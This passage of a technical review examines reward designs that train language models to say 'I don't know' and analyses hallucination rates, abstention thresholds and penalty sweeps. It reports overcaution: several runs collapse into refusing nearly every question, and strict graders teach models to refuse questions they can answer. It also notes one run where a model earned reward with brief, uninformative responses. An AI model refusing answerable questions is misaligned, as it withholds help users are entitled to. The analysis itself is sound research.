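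*TruthRL* also compared the trained 70B Llama with two commercial models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the truthfulness score was 36.8 for GPT-5, 34.0 for o3 and 29.9 for the Llama, up from 22.1 before training. The Llama had the lowest hallucination rate, at 21.0% against 28.3% for GPT-5 and 32.7% for o3. But it answered only 51% of the questions correctly, with or without the training, while the OpenAI models answered about 65% correctly. *TruthRL* describes the result as competitive with production models, which is fair if judged by wrong answers. On truthfulness, the trained Llama's only win was over o3 on CRAG. Both OpenAI models are more than a year old, so the comparison doesn't show how the method would fare against current ones.

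In that comparison, Llama 3.3 70B was both the model under test and the usual grader. A grader can favour answers that resemble its own, although checking against a reference answer limits the room for this. For the 8B model, Wei and colleagues repeated the CRAG grading with two other judges. TruthRL's truthfulness score was 35.6 with Qwen2.5 72B and 39.7 with Gemma 3 27B, against 37.2 with Llama. R-Tuning, the best of the alternatives tested this way, scored between 14.9 and 18.0, so the ranking doesn't depend on the test judge. The choice of grader used in training, however, matters a great deal.

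TruthRL also tested a reward for good reasoning. A language model judged whether the reasoning gave precise information that would lead to the correct answer, and TruthRL combined that judgement with the ternary reward in three ways. Truthfulness on CRAG was 37.2 without the extra reward and 37.0, 36.1 and 35.6 with it. One likely reason it didn't help is that this kind of judge can't recognise a good abstention. When it rated the untrained model's responses, the reasoning behind correct answers scored 92% and the reasoning behind abstentions scored 0%, so an extra reward for reasoning favours answering.

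### Does the score favour the method?

The ternary model is trained directly for the default truthfulness score, so its high score partly shows that the training worked. The binary model, which is trained for accuracy, is more accurate. Comparing the models on truthfulness alone would show little about which reward is better, but the paper reports both measures. It is more useful to ask how much the ranking depends on the value given to an abstention.

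Wei and colleagues recalculated the CRAG scores for Llama with documents, counting each abstention as −0.5, 0 or 0.5. They left out the model trained with the binary reward, but its scores can be calculated from its published accuracy and hallucination rate.

| Training | Abstention counts −0.5 | Abstention counts 0 | Abstention counts 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary reward | 25.2 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
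| Binary reward | 20.7 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| R-Tuning | 5.9 | 15.2 | 24.5 |
| RFT | −6.8 | −3.7 | −0.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| None | 1.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 |

The ternary model scores higher than the binary model at all three abstention weights. At −0.5, where an abstention is penalized half as much as a wrong answer, the ternary model's lead shrinks from 16 points to less than 5. The lead disappears at a weight of about −0.7.

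Averaged over the four benchmarks, the ternary Llama model with documents abstains on 36.7 more questions in every 100 than the binary one, and gives 7.8 fewer correct answers and 28.9 fewer wrong ones. On balance, then, the answers it gave up were right about 21% of the time (7.8 out of 36.7). The ternary model is the better choice for anyone who would rather have no answer than one with a 21% chance of being right. The same calculation gives 22% for Qwen with documents, 12% for Llama from memory and 15% for Qwen from memory.

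The weights of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, and the ternary model does better at all three. Few people who ask a factual question would want an answer that is wrong four times out of five. Someone who can check answers easily might, such as a programmer who runs each suggestion against a set of tests, and the binary model is better for that person. The score favours the ternary method, but for most uses a fairer score would still rank the ternary model higher.

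### A binary reward that does not punish abstention

A binary reward can also encourage abstention, if "I don't know" earns the higher value. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 4B with such a reward. A program retrieved the passages most relevant to each response from web pages collected in advance for the prompt, and a larger model, Qwen3 32B, checked whether anything in the response contradicted them. The response earned 1 if Qwen3 32B found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earned as much as a correct answer.

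As a ternary reward, this would be (1, 1, 0), with an answering threshold of 1. A model that only maximized the reward would answer only when certain. In the earlier group of two correct answers, three abstentions and three wrong answers, the correct answers and abstentions all get an advantage of 0.77, and the wrong answers get −1.29. If a group contains only correct answers and abstentions, every response gets the same reward, so the group provides no training signal.

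The KL anchor keeps the model answering. Chen and colleagues argue that the easiest way to earn the reward while changing as little as possible is to keep giving the answers the model is confident in and abstain on the rest. Their experiments support this, but also show that the result depends heavily on the anchor's weight. With a weight of 0.001, the model in one experiment learned to avoid errors by writing brief, uninformative responses. A weight of 0.003 prevented this. Their main run for the 8B model nevertheless used 0.001, so the right weight probably varies between models. They also stopped training if the score on any of their tests of general ability fell by more than 10%.

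The 8B model's hallucination rate fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA. After training, it abstained on 55.2% of the PopQA questions and 27.5% of the GPQA questions. On PopQA, conditional accuracy rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, while overall accuracy fell by roughly two points. On GPQA, conditional accuracy was 49.4% before training and 60.9% after it, and overall accuracy fell by roughly five points. With a different prompt that asked for its best guess, the model was slightly more accurate than before training (20.6% against 20.2% on PopQA and 48.8% against 48.2% on GPQA), so training had not removed its knowledge.

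Since the check covers a whole response, this reward also works for long answers, where a single label of correct, wrong or abstaining fits badly. In biographies written by the 8B model, the average number of factual claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. Scores on instruction-following, maths and coding tests stayed about the same. The paper's baselines don't include a ternary reward, so it is unclear which reward better balances avoiding wrong answers against keeping correct ones. A clear advantage of the ternary reward is that a correct answer still earns more than an abstention when the anchor is weak.

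### Binary rewards and unanswerable questions

The results so far concern answerable questions, but Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) studied unanswerable ones in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems using PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on maths problems with missing or contradictory information, and on factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located.

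Refusal rates fell in every model. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable problems in one maths test before training and 8% afterwards. After training, three of the four models refused at most 9% of the questions in each of the three tests. The training problems all had answers, so refusing never earned a reward.

Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, made by having OpenAI's o3-mini alter ordinary problems. For these, the reward was 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for anything else. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct now refused 85% of the problems in the same maths test and 99% of the unanswerable factual questions. Its accuracy fell moderately, for example from 90% to 85% on GSM8K. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely learned to refuse maths problems at 10% and needed 30% of the training data to be unanswerable. Llama 3.1 8B's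 average accuracy fell from about 36% to 25% when half the training problems were unanswerable.

This fix is much narrower than a ternary reward. It rewards abstention only on problems labelled unanswerable, so a model that abstains on a solvable problem beyond its ability still gets 0. The tests can't establish Song and colleagues' conclusion that their models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. All the answerable questions in the evaluation were maths or science problems, and the factual test contained only questions a model should refuse, so a model that refused every factual question would do very well on it.

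### Use in released models

The clearest published case of a laboratory rewarding abstention when training a released model comes from NVIDIA. Its technical report on Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model released in June 2026, describes training more than ten specialised "teacher" models and then training the final model to imitate them. One teacher specialised in following instructions and in factual accuracy. Some of its training tasks encouraged it to abstain when uncertain instead of answering wrongly, and NVIDIA adjusted the reward for abstaining throughout training to balance accuracy against hallucination.

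This looks like a ternary reward, but the description gives no values, so we can't calculate the threshold. On OmniScience, where a higher score means fewer hallucinations, the model scored 4.8 after supervised training, 46.3 after a general stage of reinforcement learning and 78.7 in its final form. The specialised teacher scored 87.0. More than half of the model's gain came before it learned from that teacher, and the teacher's training mixed abstention tasks with several other kinds, so the effect of the abstention reward alone is unknown. NVIDIA's results also don't include accuracy on the same test, which would show how many correct answers the model gave up.

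## How do wrong-answer and refusal rates move as the values change?

Three research groups have each trained a single model several times with different reward values. In all three cases, wrong answers fell and abstentions rose as the answering threshold went up, but the size of the effect varied widely. With the values (1, 0, −1), one model abstained on 6% of its questions and another on 78%.

### The sweeps side by side

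*TruthRL* and Jha and colleagues kept the wrong-answer penalty at 1 and varied the abstention value a. The Llama rows below cover CRAG with documents. The first Llama row uses the binary reward, which is equivalent to a = −1 and so has a threshold of 0. The other rows cover MedMCQA's medical entrance-exam questions. Results are percentages of all questions.

| Model and test | a | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
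|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG | −1 | 0 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| | −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| | 0 | 0.5 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| | 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |
| Granite 3.3 2B, MedMCQA | −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0.0 |
| | −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 |
| | 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 |
| | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, MedMCQA | −0.5 | 0.25 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0.0 |
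| | −0.25 | 0.375 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| | 0 | 0.5 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| | 0.3 | 0.65 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so a share near 50% is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Granite's jump from 7% to 78% abstention is far too large to be noise, but some of Qwen's smaller changes could be. Before any training, Qwen got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong when "I don't know" was among the options. Training with a = 0 left its wrong-answer rate where it was and lowered its accuracy by about 10 points. That drop could come from the small test set or from the training itself.

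Mohamadi and colleagues held the abstention value at 0 and raised the penalty for wrong answers instead. They trained Qwen3.5 4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and Qwen3 1.7B on MedMCQA. They first taught each model the answer format in a short run with a binary reward, then did a separate run for each penalty. Their algorithm, Dr. GRPO, does not divide rewards by the group's standard deviation, so the penalty keeps its full weight. They tested on 2,538 problems from MATH and 4,183 questions from MedMCQA, with 16 responses to each.

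| Model and test | λ | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, MATH | 0 | 0 | 88.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 |
| | 1 | 0.5 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| | 2 | 0.67 | 85.8 | 6.1 | 8.2 |
| | 5 | 0.83 | 81.8 | 5.2 | 13.0 |
| | 10 | 0.91 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, MedMCQA | 0 | 0 | 50.1 | 49.9 | 0.0 |
| | 1 | 0.5 | 31.9 | 21.9 | 46.2 |
| | 2 | 0.67 | 15.9 | 5.2 | 78.9 |
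| | 5 | 0.83 | 6.3 | 0.9 | 92.8 |
| | 10 | 0.91 | under 0.4 | under 0.4 | 99.6 |

Their earliest sweep used Qwen3 1.7B on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which the solver works out which of five to seven islanders always tell the truth and which always lie. With no penalty, the model answered everything and got about 15% wrong. At a penalty of 1 it abstained on 19.5% of the puzzles, and at 10 it abstained on about 40%, with more than 99% of its answers correct. At 20 it abstained on everything. In the run with a penalty of 10, abstention reached 90% around step 80 before falling back, so the run would have looked like a failure if it had been stopped then.

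The puzzle results don't correspond exactly to thresholds, because the reward also penalized long responses. A response that ran past 4,096 tokens earned −1.5λ, and about 40% of responses did so at the start of training. If every failed attempt ran over the limit, the threshold at λ = 1 would be 60% instead of 50%. Some abstentions on these puzzles were probably a way to end the response before it reached the limit.

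### What the extra abstentions cost

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that withholding answers at random also lowers the hallucination rate. A falling rate is therefore weak evidence that a model judges well when to abstain. The accuracy of the withheld answers is more informative.

When the abstention value for Llama on CRAG rose from 0 to 0.5, the model abstained on 9.7 more questions per 100. It gave 6.1 fewer correct answers and 3.6 fewer wrong ones, so about 63% of the answers it gave up were right. The change in value raised the threshold for answering from a 50% to a 75% chance of being right. A model that followed both thresholds exactly would give up only answers with a chance in that range, and 63% is consistent with this.

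The table applies this calculation to each step in the three larger sweeps.

| Test | Change in threshold | Extra abstentions per 100 questions | Share of given-up answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 0 → 25% | 15.2 | 17% |
| CRAG | 25% → 50% | 8.6 | 13% |
| CRAG | 50% → 75% | 9.7 | 63% |
| MATH | 0 → 50% | 6.1 | 14% |
| MATH | 50% → 67% | 2.0 | 90% |
| MATH | 67% → 83% | 4.8 | 83% |
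| MATH | 83% → 91% | 21.4 | 88% |
| MedMCQA | 0 → 50% | 46.2 | 39% |
| MedMCQA | 50% → 67% | 32.7 | 49% |
| MedMCQA | 67% → 83% | 13.8 | 69% |

In seven of the ten steps the share lies between the two thresholds, and in an eighth it misses by a point. The 90% on MATH rests on a change of only two questions in 100, but the 13% on CRAG suggests that the model trained with a threshold of 25% was still answering questions it had a much lower chance of getting right. These are net differences between separately trained models, and an average of 39% could come from questions the model gets right 39% of the time or from a mixture of easy and hopeless ones. Still, on average the reward values seem to put the boundary between answering and abstaining roughly at the threshold calculated from the formula.

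The first increase in the penalty for wrong answers usually gives up the fewest correct answers per error avoided. On MATH, a penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 avoided 2.5 more wrong answers per 100 problems but lost 19 correct ones, about 7.6 for each error avoided. That is worthwhile only if an error does more than about 7.6 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, which is not true for most people checking their homework.

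The rate of wrong answers on MATH barely changed between penalties of 1 and 5, partly because of how answers were graded. About a fifth of the answers marked wrong at those penalties differed from the reference only in notation, such as a fraction typeset in a different way. These account for about one percentage point of the 5 to 6% error rate.

### Why the same values give different refusal rates

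The sweeps have one setting in common, (1, 0, −1), which has a threshold of 50%. The next table sorts the models by their accuracy under reward values that led them to answer almost every question.

| Model and test | Accuracy when answering everything | Abstention at (1, 0, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 2B, MedMCQA | 49% | 78% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, MedMCQA | 50% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG | 60% | 24% |
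| Qwen3 4B, MedMCQA | 61% | 16% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Knights and Knaves | 84% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, MATH | 88% | 6% |

Abstention falls steadily as accuracy rises, except on the puzzles, where the length limit also affects it. This is expected, because a model that is right 88% of the time has far fewer questions on which its chance of being right is below the threshold of one half than a model that is right 49% of the time. The refusal rate therefore depends on where the threshold lies relative to the model's accuracy on its training questions, not on the reward setting alone.

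This also explains why Granite's behaviour changed suddenly. Its accuracy is 49%, and its abstention rate jumped between the thresholds of 37.5% and 50%. Qwen3 4B's accuracy is 61%, and its abstention rate rose most between 50% and 65%. The task matters as much as the model. At a penalty of 5, Qwen3 1.7B abstained on about a third of the logic puzzles and 93% of the medical questions.

Average accuracy doesn't fully determine how often a model abstains. Granite and Qwen3 1.7B were about equally accurate on MedMCQA, yet one abstained far more than the other. If a model has the same chance of being right on every question, its best abstention rate jumps from 0 to 100% when the threshold passes that chance, but if its chances vary widely, the rate rises gradually. Granite may be less able to tell its good answers from its bad ones, but the two groups also used different training algorithms and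 prompts.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the role of accuracy more directly by training a small maths model with different penalties for wrong answers. The model started out about 70% accurate, which put its break-even penalty at about 2.3. Runs with penalties below that kept answering, and both runs at a penalty of about 9 ended up answering at most 3% of the problems. A run at about 2.9 also kept answering, although a model needs nearly 75% accuracy for answering to beat abstaining at that penalty. This is probably because the model got better at maths during training, which raised its break-even penalty. They did not run the control experiment that would confirm this for abstention.

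Three settings in the sweeps led the model to refuse almost every question: Granite at a = 0.3, Qwen3 1.7B on MedMCQA at a penalty of 10, and the same model on puzzles at a penalty of 20. In each, the threshold was higher than the model's average accuracy, which Che and colleagues prove is necessary for such a collapse in their model of training. It is not sufficient, because Llama on CRAG at a 75% threshold and Qwen3.5 4B on MATH at a 91% threshold also had accuracy below the threshold but kept answering most questions. Models that start out weak are especially prone to collapse. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a search agent trained from scratch with a reward of only 0.05 for refusing refused 99.9% of the time.

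Some evidence suggests that a developer may not be able to set the refusal rate through the reward at all. Zhang and colleagues retrained models with TruthRL using different abstention values a and found that coverage barely moved. But in the CRAG sweep, coverage fell from 85% to 66% as a rose from −0.5 to 0.5. The training questions may explain the difference. Under TruthRL, the size of a matters only in groups with all three outcomes, and some sets of questions will produce few such groups. Nobody has tested this explanation, so for now the smooth change in coverage with a is best treated as a result for one model on one benchmark.

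### Does each penalty produce the best model for that penalty?

If training works as intended, the model trained with a penalty of 5 should be the best choice for a user who considers a wrong answer five times as bad as a correct answer is good. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this by scoring every model at every penalty. The score is the share of correct answers minus the penalty times the share of wrong ones. These are the scores on MATH, with the best model for each penalty in bold.

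| Trained with | Scored at 0 | Scored at 1 | Scored at 2 | Scored at 5 | Scored at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | **0.890** | 0.781 | 0.671 | 0.344 | −0.202 |
| λ = 1 | 0.883 | **0.818** | **0.753** | 0.558 | 0.233 |
| λ = 2 | 0.868 | 0.809 | 0.749 | **0.571** | 0.273 |
| λ = 5 | 0.841 | 0.785 | 0.729 | 0.561 | 0.282 |
| λ = 10 | 0.640 | 0.615 | 0.591 | 0.516 | **0.392** |

The best score falls on the diagonal in three of the five columns. In the other two, a model trained with a slightly lower penalty scores higher, by 0.004 and 0.010, margins that another training run could easily reverse. The models trained at 1, 2 and 5 are nearly interchangeable. The model trained without a penalty does badly unless the scoring penalty for errors is small, and the one trained at 10 is useful only when that penalty is very high.

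The differences were larger on the logic puzzles. When the scoring penalty for a wrong answer rose from 0 to 20 points, the model trained without a penalty fell from 0.837 to −2.36, while the model trained with a penalty of 5 fell only from 0.659 to 0.547. With a scoring penalty of 20, the model trained with a penalty of 10 did best, at 0.559, because the model trained with a penalty of 20 always abstained and so scored 0.

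The same check can be made on the CRAG sweep by counting each abstention as −0.5, 0 or 0.5 points. *TruthRL* concludes that the neutral value, a = 0, gives the best balance, but it bases this on a score that counts abstentions as 0. When they count as 0.5, the model trained at a = 0.5 scores 51.6 and the neutral model scores 49.2. When they count as −0.5, the neutral model scores 25.2 and the model trained at a = −0.5 scores 23.1. The neutral value is therefore a good default for Llama on this benchmark, but someone who especially dislikes wrong answers would do slightly better with a higher value.

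### One model for every penalty

Training a separate model for each kind of user takes a lot of compute, and one model that reads the penalty from its prompt could replace them. Mohamadi and colleagues trained such a model with randomly drawn penalties, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 points, against 34 for the separate models. Their explanation is that a model that ignores the stated penalty is rewarded, on average, as if the penalty were always 3.6, the mean of the five penalties. Acting on that fixed penalty is a simple solution, the kind neural networks tend to find first. The training curves fit this explanation, since the model with varying penalties closely tracked one trained at a fixed 3.6.

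A further reason may be that a model gets little reward for learning to use the penalty stated in the prompt. Based on the scores in the table, using the matching model for each of the five penalties gives an average score of 0.682, while using the model trained at 2 for all of them gives 0.654. The difference is only about 0.03 points per question, and nearly all of it comes from the prompts with a penalty of 10. Drawing high penalties more often might help, though that would also raise the average penalty and the risk of total refusal.

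Mohamadi and colleagues note that Wu and colleagues tried something similar by putting a risk level in the prompt, and that their model also did not adapt to it. Stating the penalty in the prompt has even less effect without any penalty training. When Mohamadi and colleagues told the medical model that a wrong answer would lose 5 points instead of 1, its abstention rate fell slightly, from 6.6% to 5.9%, although a higher penalty should make it abstain more.

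### Passing a question on to a less cautious model

Models trained with different penalties can also be used in sequence, with each abstention passing the problem to the next model. Mohamadi and colleagues sent each MATH problem first to the model trained with a penalty of 10 and then, for as long as the models abstained, to those trained with penalties of 5, 2, 1 and 0. This cascade got 90.0% of the problems right and 10.0% wrong, using an average of 1.58 queries per problem. The model trained without a penalty got 88.5% right and 11.4% wrong on its own. Taking the most common of 16 answers from that model raised its accuracy to 91.1%, but used about ten times as many queries as the cascade.

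The full cascade loses most of the protection against errors because it ends with a model that always answers. Stopping after the model trained at 1 gives 88.5% right, 6.9% wrong and 4.6% abstentions, which is hardly different from the 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong that this model got alone with a single query. The main benefit of the cascade on MATH may be knowing which model answered, because answers from the most cautious one were right 96% of the time.

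On the logic puzzles, the cascade reached 88.1% accuracy with 2.2 queries on average, compared with about 84% for the model trained without a penalty. Asking the same model again also raised accuracy. The model trained at a penalty of 1 solved 77.5% of the puzzles on the first try, and 92.5% when it could try up to 64 times until it gave an answer. Its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5% and its wrong answers stayed below 8%, so it could solve most of the puzzles on which it first said "I don't know".

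## Does the model learn to abstain question by question?

Refusing questions at random lowers the hallucination rate but leaves conditional accuracy, the accuracy on questions the model answers, unchanged. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and then refuses 25 at random, it loses about 15 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so its conditional accuracy is still about 60%. Selective abstention, where the model mainly refuses questions it would have got wrong, raises conditional accuracy.

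### A test for any results table

A simple test of whether a model abstains question by question uses two models that differ only in whether training rewarded abstaining. The first step is to compare their conditional accuracy. The second is to divide the fall in wrong answers by the rise in refusals, which gives the share of new refusals that replaced an error. Random refusals would replace errors at about the error rate of the model trained without that reward, so the share should be higher than that rate if the other model abstains selectively.

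On CRAG, with documents, the Llama model trained with a binary reward in *TruthRL* got 60.3% of questions right and 39.5% wrong, while the one trained with a ternary reward got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong. Refusals rose by 23.8 points and errors fell by 20.1, so about five in six new refusals replaced an error. If the model had refused at random, about two in five would have. The same calculation works for the other three benchmarks. The table's last column gives the conditional accuracy if every new refusal had replaced an error.

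| Benchmark | New refusals per 100 questions | Share that replaced errors | Share if random | Conditional accuracy, binary | Conditional accuracy, ternary | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 23.8 | 84% | 40% | 60% | 74% | 79% |
| Natural Questions | 21.4 | 73% | 41% | 60% | 68% | 76% |
| HotpotQA | 32.7 | 68% | 37% | 63% | 78% | 94% |
| MuSiQue | 68.9 | 84% | 74% | 26% | 49% | 84% |

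On all four datasets, the model's refusals replaced errors more often than random refusals would have, although it was trained only on CRAG. The share of refusals that replaced errors is the same on MuSiQue as on CRAG, but the binary model gets 73.7% of MuSiQue wrong, so even random refusals there would mostly replace errors. The ternary model still answered 15.0% of MuSiQue correctly, compared with about 8% if it had refused at random, so its refusals were selective, but much less so than on CRAG.

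R-Tuning, a supervised method that teaches refusal by example, also produces selective refusals. Compared with plain supervised fine-tuning on CRAG, 88% of its refusals replaced errors, against 49% expected by chance, and conditional accuracy rose from 51% to 59%, out of a possible 62%. A ternary reward is therefore not the only way to get selective refusals, but on CRAG the model trained with it refused more of its errors and answered more questions correctly than the R-Tuning model.

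One weakness of this test is that conditional accuracy also rises when a model gets better at answering. This happened in *TruthRL* on comparison questions from CRAG, such as which of two things is larger. These questions invite guessing because they contain the candidate answers. Llama's hallucination rate on them fell from 39.8% before training to 16.5% after it, which the paper presents as robustness to questions that bait hallucinations. But refusals rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, while accuracy rose from 49.5% to 68.9%, so most of the drop in hallucinations came from more correct answers. The paper reports no result for a binary reward on these questions, so the gain may owe little to the value the reward assigns to abstaining. The percentages also fit a set of only about 100 questions, in which case refusals rose by four questions.

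Separating the two effects requires following individual questions through training. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which answered short factual questions from memory. The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a rejected answer, which gives the same confidence threshold for answering as (1, 0, −1). Of the gain in conditional accuracy on new questions, 95% came from choosing which questions to answer and 5% from changed answers. The KL anchor had a weight of 0.2, 200 times the weight in TruthRL, so the models had little freedom to change their answers. The split could be quite different with a weaker anchor.

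Small test sets also make selection hard to measure. In the experiments of Jha and colleagues, Granite's conditional accuracy on medical questions rose from 48% before training, with "I don't know" among the options, to 71% after training with a = 0. But the trained model answered only 21% of about 100 questions, so the 71% is about 15 right answers out of 21, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a half to nearly nine in ten. Granite trained with a = −0.5 answered every question, and it was wrong on 57% of those the a = 0 model refused. Random refusals would give 51%.

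Qwen's conditional accuracy fell slightly, from 71% before training to 67% after training at a = 0. That was still higher than the 61% it reached when trained at a = −0.5, and at a = 0.3 it reached 82%. Training seems to have lowered this model's accuracy whatever the abstention value, so a comparison with the untrained model mixes that loss with the effect of refusing. It is better to compare it with a model that had the same training and kept answering.

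### Asking another model the refused questions

Subtracting totals can't show which questions a model refused, so Mohamadi and colleagues checked directly. For each model trained with a penalty, they listed the questions on which it abstained in at least half of its 16 responses. They then measured how accurately the model trained without a penalty, which almost never abstains, answered those questions. If refusals were random, its accuracy on them would match its accuracy on the whole test. The accuracy on the remaining questions, given below, is calculated from the published figures.

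| Test | Penalty λ of the refusing model | Questions refused | No-penalty model's accuracy on them | Its accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1 | 154 of 2,538 | 33.6% | 92.0% |
| MATH | 2 | 200 | 41.4% | 92.5% |
| MATH | 5 | 321 | 54.8% | 93.4% |
| MATH | 10 | 878 | 75.2% | 95.5% |
| MedMCQA | 1 | 2,020 of 4,183 | 37.6% | 61.8% |
| MedMCQA | 2 | 3,448 | 43.6% | 80.6% |
| MedQA | 1 | 292 of 1,273 | 36.0% | 57.4% |
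| MedQA | 2 | 985 | 45.3% | 77.1% |

On MATH with λ = 1, accuracy is 58 points lower on the refused problems than on the rest, which is hard to explain unless the model is selecting which problems to refuse. The gap is 24 points on MedMCQA, where the model either knows the fact or doesn't and so has less information for deciding whether to abstain. Accuracy on refused questions rises with the penalty, as it should, because a higher penalty raises the confidence the model needs before answering.

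Mohamadi and colleagues add that, for every model in the comparison, refusing these questions scored better under the model's own penalty than giving the no-penalty model's answers. On MATH, this is good evidence of question-by-question abstention at penalties of 1, 2 and 5, where answering the whole test would have earned a positive score. It is no evidence at a penalty of 10, because the threshold is then 91% and the no-penalty model is 88.5% accurate, so even a random selection of problems would have been better left unanswered.

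### Refusals on hard questions

Another way to check whether a model abstains selectively is to sort questions by difficulty. *TruthRL* examined the CRAG questions that almost none of the methods it compared could answer. The models trained with supervised fine-tuning or binary rewards got nearly all of them wrong. The ternary model abstained on 84.5% of them and got 15.5% wrong, although it abstained on only 24.0% of the whole test.

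Part of that contrast comes from how the subset was made. The ternary model got none of these questions right, so its 84.5% refusal rate on them is best compared with its rate on all the questions it failed to answer correctly, which was 55% (24.0 out of 43.4). A model whose refusals had nothing to do with difficulty would refuse about 55% of a subset like this one. The 84.5% is well above that, but by a smaller margin than the raw figures suggest.

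Mohamadi and colleagues labeled their logic puzzles easy or hard in advance, according to how many nested "if" statements each contained and whether it used "if and only if". A third of the puzzles were hard, and the model was not shown the labels. Models trained with a penalty abstained on 5–15% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones (about 10% and 60% with λ = 1), while the model trained without one abstained on almost none of either. The model with λ = 10 refused nearly everything at one point in training, then resumed answering only the easy puzzles. Between steps 80 and 300, its abstention rate fell from 97% to 10% on the easy puzzles and stayed above 95% on the hard ones.

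Some of this gap is probably due to the length limit, which early in training cut off about 90% of the responses to hard puzzles and 25% of those to easy ones. The prompt also told the model to say "I don't know" if it could not reach a clear answer within the limit. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 abstentions and found that in 59% the model gave effort as the reason, with phrases like "This is taking too long". In only 23% did it say that the puzzle was too hard, and in 14% it had reached a contradiction or another impasse. Most of the stated reasons fit this explanation, though they may not be the real ones.

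### Difficulty, type of question, or the model's own knowledge?

A model could produce all of these results without being able to tell which individual questions it can answer. Nested "if" statements are visible in a puzzle's text, so a rule like "refuse puzzles with many of them" would do nearly as well as the model with λ = 10. A model might also learn that it usually gets questions about obscure films wrong and refuse them all, including any it could answer. This is still useful to users, but it's a cruder skill than telling which of two similar questions it can answer.

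Yue and Vance found direct evidence that models learn to refuse by kind of question. They trained models with graders that made deliberate mistakes on PopQA, which sorts its questions into kinds, such as capitals and film directors. One grader rejected 80% of right answers on eight kinds of question and 20% on the others. After training, the model refused new questions of those eight kinds, and the effect was 77–87% as large as on the training questions. Another grader rejected right answers on a random half of the questions of every kind, so the model couldn't tell from a new question's wording which half it was in. The effect on new questions was then about 4% as large as on the training questions, which is indistinguishable from zero. These results suggest that refusals spread to new questions through features the model can see, so a strict grader can teach a model to refuse questions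 whose answers it knows.

But models may still use more than the type of question. In the same experiments, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each new question from the untrained model and had it abstain where the fewest samples agreed, on exactly as many questions as the trained model refused. On a scale where a correct answer is worth 100 points and an abstention 50, models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points lower than this rule on average, and lower in all six combinations of model and dataset. However, the trained models needed only one response per question, while the rule needs 32.

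The table shows how the untrained model's answers changed after training, averaged over the same six combinations. It excludes runs that collapsed into refusing nearly everything.

| Untrained model's usual answer | Refused after training with the answer key | Refused by the sampling rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, fewer than 20 of 32 samples agree | 68% | 81% |
| Wrong, at least 20 agree | 45% | 26% |
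| Right, fewer than 20 agree | 44% | 63% |
| Right, at least 20 agree | 22% | 16% |

The trained models mostly refused questions the untrained model had been unsure about, as a model would if it had learned to use its own uncertainty. They avoided more of the confident errors than the rule did, but they also refused more of the questions with confident right answers. Confident right answers were about six times as common as confident errors, so the extra refusals did not improve the score. The trained models refused more than a fifth of the questions that the untrained model had answered consistently and correctly.

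Training seems to have changed when the models answered while leaving their knowledge mostly intact. Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" to force the trained models to answer every question. Again leaving out collapsed runs, those trained with the answer key came within half a point of the untrained model's accuracy. On the questions they had refused, they were right about as often as the untrained model.

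The information they used was also present before training. Yue and Vance fitted a logistic regression classifier to the untrained model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt. With 750 labelled questions, the classifier's decisions about when to answer earned 71.6 points for Qwen on PopQA, against 71.4 for reinforcement learning with the answer key. For Llama the figures were 83.4 and 83.7. Because the classifier uses only the question, it can't show whether the signal reflects not knowing the particular answer or doing badly on similar questions. It is probably some of each.

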